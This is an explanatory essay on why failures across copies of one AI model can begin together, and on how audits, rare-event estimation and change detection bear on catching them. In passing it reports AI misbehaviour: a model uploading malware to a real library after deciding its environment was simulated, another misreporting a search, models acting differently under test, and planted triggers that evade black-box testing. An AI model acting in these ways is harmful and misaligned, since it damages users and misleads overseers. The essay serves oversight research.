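# Detection latency and the simultaneous failure of many AI instances

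## Why copies of one model can fail together

Detection latency is the time from the start of a failure to an alarm that people or machines act on. It matters especially for AI models because a developer runs many copies of one model, and they all have the same flaws. When a flaw shows up in a few copies, the developer knows the rest are at risk and can fix them all with one change to the model. But noticing the flaw and making the change take time, and if the flaw shows up in every copy within an hour, it is too late for an early warning to help.

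An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. All the instances of a model in use at a given time make up its fleet. Fleets are large and serve many industries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can harm several sectors at once.

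### What the copies share

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next fragment of text. All instances of a model use the same weights, but they differ in the text they receive and in the random draws that select each fragment. Two instances that receive the same request may therefore answer differently, though any given answer is as likely from one as from the other. A model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in given kinds of situations, come from the weights, so all instances share them.

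Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small, self-published experiment of November 2026, asked forty fresh instances of one Claude model (Claude is the model family of the American developer Anthropic) for a number from 1 to 100. All forty gave 37. Forty rolls of a fair hundred-sided die would produce 0.4 37s on average. When asked for a number that few of the other instances would give, most instances searched their surroundings for a source of randomness, found a session identifier and reduced it by hand to a number. Eighteen of the forty arrived at 60, because all of them had the same identifier. When the request disclosed that they shared the identifier, the answers clustered again, at 58 and 86. Collisions fell to about the rate for dice only when each instance had something of its own to work from, such as a private token or a shuffled list. The task was harmless, and the experiment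 supports only limited conclusions. Still, a shared disposition alone was enough to produce the 37s, and combined with a shared input it produced the 60s even though the instances had been told to diverge.

A model's dispositions depend on the situation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic studied 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and found that its models differ in how readily they warn, comfort or object, and that their manner also shifts with the language of the conversation. A flaw could likewise be confined to one language or one type of request, and instances that never encounter that situation will never show the flaw, even though they have it.

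Anthropic treats a model's answers as general rules of conduct. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks the model to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most are curious or want to stay safe, a few may mean harm, and the model usually cannot check. Its decisions are therefore "more like *policies* than individual choices", according to the section "The role of intentions and context". Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm.

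The exercise is about users with mixed intentions, but it also applies to mistakes, because a bad policy is bad in every conversation it covers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes this point when it explains why a model that comes upon apparent fraud during a task should be slow to act on its own judgment (Askell, Carlsmith et al., edition dated 21 January 2026, "Having broadly good values and judgment", pp. 56–57). One reason it gives is that Claude operates at scale, so "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. The duplication depends on shared weights as well as scale. Copies of one model are likely to make the same error because they have the same weights, whereas many of the errors made by ten thousand human advisers would differ from one adviser to the next.

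### Correlation, timing and severity

Failures are correlated when they share a cause, so that one instance failing makes it more likely that others will, now or later. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance that a new model has a flaw that makes it misread half of all prescriptions of a certain kind, and assumes that without the flaw it reads them all correctly. Before any evidence, the chance that an instance misreads the next such prescription is 0.5 percent. Once one instance has misread one, the developer knows that the flaw exists, and every instance has a 50 percent chance of misreading the next one it sees.

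Any measure of correlation between models depends on a baseline for how often they would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear when the analyst picks a different baseline, because many models get the same hard questions wrong. The shared failures may then come from the questions and have little to do with the models' weights, in which case a developer would gain nothing by replacing half the fleet with another company's model.

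Even when the cause lies in the models, mixing different models only partly helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed. The problem seems to worsen with capability. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Identical copies are the extreme case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a formal result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using the same classification model make perfectly correlated errors. For copies of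 a language model, perfect correlation is an upper limit, because their contexts and random draws still differ.

Simultaneous onset is the narrower case in which correlated failures begin across many instances in less time than it takes to stop them. If the starting times are spread over six hours (the onset spread), the onset is simultaneous for a developer who needs a day to react and gradual for one who needs a minute. Instances can start failing at about the same time because they all react to the same information, or because an error passes from one to another through a network. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) mentions both routes.

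A catastrophic failure is one that causes harm no later correction can repair. The term refers only to severity, so a single instance can cause one.

The notions come apart in simple imagined cases:

- A model gives the wrong year for a treaty whenever a user asks. Users ask a few times a month, and nobody comes to much harm. The failures are correlated, with neither simultaneous onset nor catastrophe.
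- At midnight on New Year's Eve, every instance of a scheduling assistant starts to put the old year on its emails, and the recipients shrug. This is simultaneous onset without catastrophe. It can't be simultaneous onset without correlation, since the definition requires a common cause. Two instances that break in the same minute for unrelated reasons are just a coincidence, and a large fleet will produce plenty of those.
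- One instance deletes the only copy of a hospital's records after a freak sequence of random draws that a million further runs would not repeat. That is a catastrophe with no correlation and no simultaneous onset.

### From onset to repair

Several things have to happen between the start of a failure and its repair. A fleet of AI instances that handles hotel bookings might start charging some guests in the wrong currency at nine on a Monday morning.

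1. Evidence appears. At 11:00 the first guest complains.
2. Somebody reviews it. At 15:00 a support worker reads the complaint and compares it with the booking log.
3. Somebody raises an alarm. At 16:00, after two more complaints, the support worker calls the engineers, who drop their other work.
4. The engineers find the cause. By 19:00 they have traced the charges to that morning's update of the model.
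5. The behaviour stops. By 20:00 they have put the whole fleet back on the previous version.
6. The developer repairs the flaw. Three weeks later a retrained version goes out.

The detection latency here is seven hours, from 9:00 to 16:00. The response delay, which runs from the alarm until the harmful behaviour has stopped across the fleet, is another four hours. Guests lose money during both, so the harm depends on their sum and on how fast the failure spreads. In the three weeks before the repair, the developer could not use its update, but guests lost no more money. Engineers can swap the fourth and fifth steps, and often should, because they can go back to an older version without knowing what is wrong with the new one.

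Stopping a harm does not repair the flaw behind it. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in summer 2026, in which the company's model Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library because it had wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was a simulation. The malware was removed within an hour, but removing it did not change the model's weights or whatever disposition had led to the upload.

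### The case for relying on fleet-wide monitoring

A developer who wants to rely on monitoring can argue as follows.

1. A shared flaw recurs across instances.
2. Because it recurs, records pooled from many instances contain evidence of it.
3. One correction reaches every instance.
4. The harm done before the correction is tolerable.

If all four hold, the developer can release a model with undiscovered flaws and count on finding and removing them in use. Anthropic does not set out the argument in this form, but its constitution contains most of it. Anthropic writes that it can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. It wants humans to be able to correct a model's flaws "before they proliferate". It also holds that humanity can get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI as long as it avoids irrecoverable mistakes, which is close to premise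 4.

Premise 1 follows from the shared weights and is hard to dispute if it means only that the flaw recurs wherever the situation that triggers it recurs.

Pooling supports premise 2. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out that many instances exist only briefly and do one subtask without information about where it fits, so what looks like an oddity within one conversation may be recognisable as a pattern only across thousands. Rare triggers threaten this premise. A trigger is the input, date, event or state of the world that sets off a fault, and a dormant fault is one that is present in every instance but does nothing until its trigger occurs. A bigger fleet will run into the trigger sooner if it arises by chance in each conversation separately, but if the trigger is a future date, even a million instances will produce only records of good conduct until that date.

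Premise 2 faces a further difficulty when models do the reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when the same model writes software and checks it, it will tend to miss the same weaknesses in both roles. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises the same worry about an investment system in which 21 agents construct portfolios and review each other's work. If the agents share one base model, it warns, their apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". Anthropic's study of its models' values has a mild form of the problem, since it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, to label the conversations. In such cases, a flaw may recur constantly and leave evidence in the logs without triggering an alarm.

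Premise 3 holds well for models that run on machines the developer controls. It fails for stolen weights, a possibility the constitution explicitly mentions. A correction that reaches every instance can also give them all the same new flaw at once. Anthropic reports that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might generalise this into caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This risk is one reason to try a correction first on a small part of the fleet, called a canary.

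Premise 4 rests on the low-stakes condition, the assumption that a small number of decisions made before correction is possible will not do unacceptable harm. A single catastrophic decision would violate it. Simultaneous onset threatens premise 4 differently, because the number of decisions made before correction is no longer small. Each may be minor, and might have been tolerable as the first of a slow series. But the argument depends on early failures prompting a correction that protects later instances, and with simultaneous onset hardly any instances fail late enough to benefit.

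### One flaw in two fleets

Two hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 instances running on the same weights. Each instance pays one company's bills, but a flaw in the model makes it pay each bill twice on the last day of that company's financial year. In the first fleet, the companies' financial years end on dates spread evenly over the year, so about 27 instances fail each day. In the second, every financial year ends on 31 December, so all 10,000 instances fail that day. If nobody fixed the flaw, each fleet would produce 10,000 failures in a year.

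Both fleets start work on 1 January, and the developer needs two days to stop a failure once it begins. In the fleet with scattered dates, about 55 companies pay double before the developer steps in, and the rest never do. The December fleet makes no double payments for the first 364 days, so its developer could read every transaction record from that period and find no instance of the flaw. On 31 December all 10,000 companies pay double. Cutting the delay from two days to one would have spared about 27 companies in the scattered fleet and none in the December fleet.

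## What sampling a model's behaviour can reveal

A developer rarely has enough reviewers to check everything a large fleet of AI instances does. A statistical audit instead uses a sample of the model's behaviour to estimate how often it errs. Audits are good at finding faults that appear occasionally in ordinary use, but they cannot detect a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

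Suppose that each interaction goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. A single interaction then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error in a sample of n is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model errs on average once in 1,000 interactions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of containing an error, so more than a third of such samples will contain no errors.

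An auditor who has found no errors in n samples can calculate how large p could still be. If the chance of a clean record is 5 percent, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", n clean samples put p below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which means that if p were higher, a clean record of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty.

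Take a fleet that handles 10 million interactions a day, of which the developer audits 1 percent at random, or 100,000.

| The fault strikes once in | Failures a day in the fleet | Failures a day in the sample | Clean days needed to put the rate below this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The audit will almost certainly catch the most common of these faults on the first day, since the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. Bounding a fault's rate at 1 in a million takes 3 million clean samples, or 30 days of auditing, and in that time such a fault would occur about 300 times across the fleet. Bounding the fault in the last row would take more than eight years. Auditing every interaction would cut that to 30 days, but few developers could afford it, and the sampling has to start again with each new version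 of the model.

OpenAI now does some of this sampling before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared predicted with actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated environment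 and the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, but it was more accurate where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The method still relies on sampling, so the sample size limits how rare a failure it can detect. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

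### Reviewers who miss errors, and samples that repeat themselves

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only a fraction s of them, the audit finds errors at the rate p × s, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). The 30 days become 60 if reviewers catch half the errors, and 3,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

Nobody knows s for a kind of error that has not yet been found, because a developer can measure it only on errors it already knows about or has planted. Williams and colleagues likewise split coverage into sample size and the auditor's sensitivity. Their evidence on sensitivity is limited, as they admit. The automated audit would have caught the calculator habit before release, but that is a single behaviour and a fairly common one.

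False alarms also matter when the fault is rare. In the example above, a reviewer who wrongly flags one sound interaction in 10,000 will raise ten false alarms a day, while a one-in-a-million fault will produce one true case every ten days. Somebody then has to find one real failure among a hundred false alarms.

The formula also assumes that sampled interactions are independent. Often they aren't, because they come in batches that share a customer, template or document, and if one interaction in a batch is sound, the rest probably are too. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sampled interactions in each batch and ρ is the correlation within a batch. The correlation is 0 when the interactions are unrelated and 1 when either all of a batch fail or none do. Dividing the sample size by the design effect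 gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 100,000 audited interactions come from 1,000 business customers, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between interactions from the same customer. The design effect is 10.9, and the effective sample is only about 9,200. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault now takes about 327 days, even if the customers are new every day. Statisticians devised the design-effect formula for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide when the record shows no errors. Agents add further dependence because one task affects the next through memory and tools. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes such workflows because its estimates assume that tasks are independent.

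### When the trigger has not occurred

Poor reviewers and repetitive samples weaken an audit, but a developer can make up for both with more samples, as long as the reviewers catch some of the errors and new batches keep arriving. A dormant fault is different. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fault exists after an audit equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

probability of the record if the fault exists ÷ probability of the record if it does not

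If a model has a fault that strikes at random once in a million interactions, it has a 5 percent chance of producing 3 million clean samples, whereas a model without the fault is certain to produce them. Seeing 3 million clean samples therefore divides the odds of the fault by 20, so a developer who had thought the fault 1 percent likely should now think it about 0.05 percent likely.

If the fault appears only from a certain date, models with and without it will both produce a clean record with probability 1 until then. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has the fault stays at 1 percent, however many samples it takes before that date. Better reviewers would not help either. The developer of the December bill-paying fleet was in this position for 364 days.

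Here the rule of three gives a valid upper bound on the model's error rate under the conditions the auditor sampled, and the true rate under those conditions is zero before 31 December. The mistake is applying that bound to conditions that have not come up.

Many triggers affect every instance at once but occur at unpredictable times. Suppose a fleet of agents has a fault that appears whenever a stock exchange suspends trading, which could happen on any day. All instances meet the event together, so each day is a single trial, however many conversations it contains. Thirty days without a failure then put an upper bound of roughly 3/30, or 10 percent, on the daily chance of such a failure, even though the developer has audited 3 million interactions. The design effect gives the same result, since with ρ = 1 and 100,000 interactions in each day's batch, the effective sample size is 30. The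 developer would learn more about this fault from one day with a trading suspension than from a year without one.

### Why engineers gave up on testing for extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. The usual requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

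In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar figure, starting from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce that to 114 years, but a single failure is too little evidence for a sound estimate.

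Repairing bugs during testing doesn't make the approach workable. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six successive repairs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain are those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

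They also ask what a tester with no prior opinion of a program may conclude from a failure-free run. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a failure-free run, the odds of another run as long are only even, so a tester needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. By the same formula, a failure-free month supports 95 percent confidence in little more than the next day and a half. A tester who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs a median time to failure of a million must, in effect, have believed in the million before testing began. That belief has to rest on other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with very similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini find such evidence too weak to justify it for complex software. The old record also doesn't fully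 apply after a repair, since the repair may introduce a new fault. The same concern applies to a retrained model.

The number of test hours required is less of an obstacle for AI than it once was, since a million instances running around the clock would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and they deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they add that once tests are long enough, the doubt is about the equipment that runs them and the "oracle", the means of telling a right answer from a wrong one. For a language model the oracle is often another language model, which is much less trustworthy than a check on whether a flight computer produced the right number. A million instance-years gathered within one calendar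 year also cover only that year's dates and events, including a single New Year's Eve.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Tests can provide more information than a count of errors. A developer can sometimes measure the probability of a harmful reply to a given query even when no harmful reply has appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. They compute it for each test query, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

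Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top tenth have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, the top hundredth at least 10⁻⁴ and the top thousandth at least 10⁻². The exponent halves each time the fraction of queries shrinks tenfold. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 queries should elicit the behaviour about one time in ten, even though the test might well never have elicited it.

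Jones and colleagues tested forecasting on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the instructions among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical fit. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the model's standing instructions.

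These results are good for so little data, but they have limits. Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller test on full replies, forecasts of when some query would succeed more often than not were right 75 percent of the time. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

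A second approach targets the rare outputs directly, usually by importance sampling. The tester draws from an altered source that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose an altered model gives harmful replies in 100 of 1,000 draws, and each of those replies was 10,000 times more likely to come from it than from the original. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.1 divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand draws from the original would very probably have contained no harmful reply.

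Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt with three tiny models. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word or word fragment on random input, for outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They established the true rates with 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each method 65,536 runs. Searching for inputs that favour the output, and correcting for the search, worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations did worse, though better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because a search is likely to fail where the triggering inputs are hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirm that for the rarest outputs the search often finds nothing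 and puts the probability at zero. Their own method uses activations and avoids many of these zeros, but it too can err, and an older method that tends to overestimate does better when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

Later work moved to larger models and to the randomness in a model's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) pushes a model's activations towards unsafe answers and uses the result as the altered source. Its estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also shows that one reply per query is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74 percent at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the weights instead and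 reaches events as rare as one in a billion for a fixed input. For the rarest of these, in which particular tokens appeared, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, though the paper tested only models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

Other methods do without the altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only the original and shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on the kinds of question where failures cluster. It estimates error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 to within about 1 percent of their value. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no access to a model's internals,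 so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long replies, sometimes with only 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

All these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. Several also rely on a language model to recognise it, and Angell and colleagues concede that a capable misaligned system could do harm that such a judge would miss.

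### Which triggers extrapolation can reach

Extrapolation works when a failure has near misses, as it does when the failure depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst of 25 rephrasings. Testing only the original wording would have badly misled a developer. But estimates from a varied set of wordings help predict the risk from untested ones. When Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their rephrased queries to predict the worst risk among the rest, the prediction was close. Extrapolation can also cover failures that come from unlucky random draws, because the probability of the bad reply is above zero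 on every attempt.

A failure triggered by a date may not become more likely as the date approaches. A model that pays bills twice on 31 December may be no more likely than a sound model to do so on 30 December. Its elicitation probabilities on all earlier dates would then match the sound model's, and so would any curve a forecaster fits to them. The same can be true of failures triggered by a new tool or by a world event that changes what users ask. Williams and colleagues say that even skewing their sample towards likely failures would not be enough if a model's new abilities bring risks that old conversations do not elicit.

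A developer can test for some of these triggers by including them in the input, for example by telling the model that it is 31 December. Sampling can then reveal the triggered behaviour, provided that the model does not behave differently because it detects the test. But the developer first has to think of the trigger or search for it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some triggers that provably no efficient black-box test (one that only supplies inputs and reads outputs) will find.

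## How much harm is done before a fleet is stopped

A dormant fault produces no evidence for an auditor to find until its trigger occurs, and by then it is also causing harm. The harm a fleet does before it stops depends partly on how long it takes to tell a real change from bad luck, and partly on how long people then take to act.

### How quickly an alarm can come

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for telling a real change from bad luck. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A detector receives observations one at a time, such as actions that a reviewer has marked good or bad. At some unknown moment, the share of bad ones rises. A more sensitive detector catches the fault sooner but raises more false alarms.

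In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running score and updates it after each observation:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(probability of the observation after the change ÷ probability before it))

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a fleet's rate of bad actions rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A bad action is 1,000 times more likely after the change, so it adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to the score. A good action is about 1 percent less likely, so it subtracts about 0.01. After a single bad action, about 700 good ones bring the score back to zero, but four bad actions within a few hundred observations push it above 20. The score cannot fall below zero. If it could, a long run of good actions would push it far below zero and delay the alarm when a new fault appeared.

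Two quantities determine how long the alarm takes. The first, γ (gamma), is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. The other, I, is the information per observation, meaning the average of the logarithm above once the change has happened. It is large if behaviour before and after the change looks very different, and zero if it looks the same. The expected number of observations between the change and the alarm is about

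ln(γ) ÷ I

Itkin (2026) explains the formula in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. To keep false alarms to the rate set by γ, the detector must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation supplies I units on average.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules come close to the best possible performance when false alarms are rare. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of Lorden's work, explain that he judged each rule by its delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the most misleading history. By that measure, CUSUM's delay approaches ln(γ)/I as γ grows, and no rule can do better. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms from one in a million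 observations to one in a billion lengthens the delay by only half.

These results assume that the observations are independent and that the developer knows how good and bad behaviour are distributed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that change detection should become a central tool for monitoring deployed models, but points out that a model's interactions depend on one another. It also notes that prompts, documents and tools change as well as the model, so an alarm may mean only that the users have changed.

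Real detectors can also be far slower than the bound. Itkin tested how quickly several of them noticed that a model's answer had begun to include invented claims. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), the bound was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the onset, but they caught fewer than a third of onsets. Counting the misses raised their average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. One reason for the gap was that the learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements.

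### Counting the bad actions

Suppose a fleet takes N actions an hour, the developer monitors a fraction m of them, and after the change a fraction p are bad. The alarm requires ln(γ)/I monitored actions, so the fleet as a whole takes ln(γ)/(m × I) actions before it sounds. Then comes a fixed delay of D hours, made up of the time the evidence waits for a reviewer and the response delay. The fleet takes another N × D actions in that time. A fraction p of all these actions are bad, which gives

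bad actions before the stop ≈ p × ln(γ) ÷ (m × I) + p × N × D

Fleet size appears only in the fixed term. A larger fleet does more harm per minute but also produces evidence faster, and the two effects cancel in the statistical term.

Suppose a fleet takes 1 million actions an hour and the developer monitors 1 percent of them. The rate of bad actions jumps from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, as in the example above, and γ is one billion. Of every 100 observations after the change, one adds 6.9 to the score and 99 subtract about 0.01 each, so I is about 0.059. Since ln(γ) is 20.7, the alarm takes about 350 observations to go off.

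| | 1 million actions an hour | 10 million actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Bad actions before the alarm | 350 | 350 |
| Further bad actions if the fixed delay is 40 minutes | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Further bad actions if the fixed delay is two days | 480,000 | 4.8 million |

The figure of 350 is approximate. Each bad action moves the score by about a third of the threshold, so the alarm would come with the third or fourth bad action in the sample, after 300 to 400 observations. The larger fleet also produces a billion observations in a tenth of the time, so it would have a false alarm about every 14 months instead of every 11 years. Raising γ to ten billion would restore the 11-year interval but increase the 350 bad actions to about 390.

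After a jump this large, better monitoring helps the developer of the smaller fleet very little. Checking every action instead of 1 percent would reduce the bad actions before detection from 350 to three or four, but shortening the response by about two minutes would prevent as many. Even a detector ten times slower than the bound, as Itkin's was on the onsets it caught, would let through only 3,500 bad actions, compared with 480,000 during a two-day response.

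The balance is different when the change is slight. If the rate of bad actions doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, each observation provides so little information that it takes 5.4 million to trigger the alarm. The smaller fleet would reach that number in 22 days, after about 10,700 bad actions, half of which would have happened anyway. Taking two days to respond would add fewer than 1,000 more. The larger fleet would trigger the alarm in a little over two days, but it would also have taken about 10,700 bad actions by then. Monitoring a larger share of actions would reduce the number of bad actions before the alarm.

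Reviewers' mistakes reduce I, the information per observation. If they wrongly flag one good action in 1,000, the share of flagged actions in the first example rises about elevenfold instead of a thousandfold, and the alarm takes about 1,270 observations instead of 350. If they can't recognise the fault at all, I is zero and the fault never triggers the alarm.

Stopping a fleet does not undo what it has already done. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider an imaginary robot maker that uses an AI agent to write product code. One possible safeguard is to shut the agent down once monitoring catches it misbehaving. But detection and shutdown take time, and by then the agent's code may be running in robots that customers have bought. They propose reviewing the code before it enters the product.

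### When instances fail at different times

In these examples the whole fleet changed at once. If instances start failing at different times, detecting the early failures can protect the rest, as it did in the first bill-paying fleet.

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 instances, all have the same fault, and each will commit one harmful act. The times of these acts follow a normal distribution. The developer recognises the first act as a failure and stops the fleet two days after it happens. If the standard deviation of the times is 10 days, the first act typically comes about 38 days before the average one, so usually only one or two instances have acted by the time the fleet is stopped. If the standard deviation is one hour, all 10,000 have acted within about eight hours, roughly 40 hours before the fleet is stopped.

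| Standard deviation of the onset times | Instances that typically act before the stop |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 or 2 |
| 2 days | 25 |
| 1 day | 350 |
| 12 hours | 5,700 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 |

The amount of harm depends on the ratio of the delay to the onset spread. The developer of the fleet in the last row would have to stop it within 12 minutes to keep the harm as low as in the first row.

The harm also depends heavily on how soon the developer recognises the first failure. It may look like an odd complaint from one customer, and the developer may see a pattern only after several more. With a standard deviation of 10 days, about 20 instances will have acted by the time of the stop if recognition takes ten failures, and about 170 if it takes a hundred, so most of the fleet is still stopped before it acts. With a standard deviation of one hour, late recognition makes no difference, because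 even prompt recognition would not have prevented any harm.

The bell curve helps the developer because one instance fails weeks before most of the others. If the same 10,000 onsets came at an even rate over about 35 days, their standard deviation would still be 10 days, but nearly 580 instances would act within two days of the first. With a trigger such as a date, there may be no early failures at all. A developer who wants to rely on early failures therefore needs more reason to expect them than a wide average spread.

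### The low-stakes condition

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the low-stakes condition, under which delays like these would be tolerable. When it holds, only a system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the total number of decisions the system makes.
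- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost compared with an alternative, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions: training can take account of everything up to one decision by the time the system makes the decision k steps later.

The aim is to keep the regret, meaning the total loss compared with a system that behaves as intended, within O(ρk√T), which is at most some constant times ρ × k × √T, where T is the number of decisions. When the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition as a requirement that ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining corrects it, be small relative to the total value at stake.

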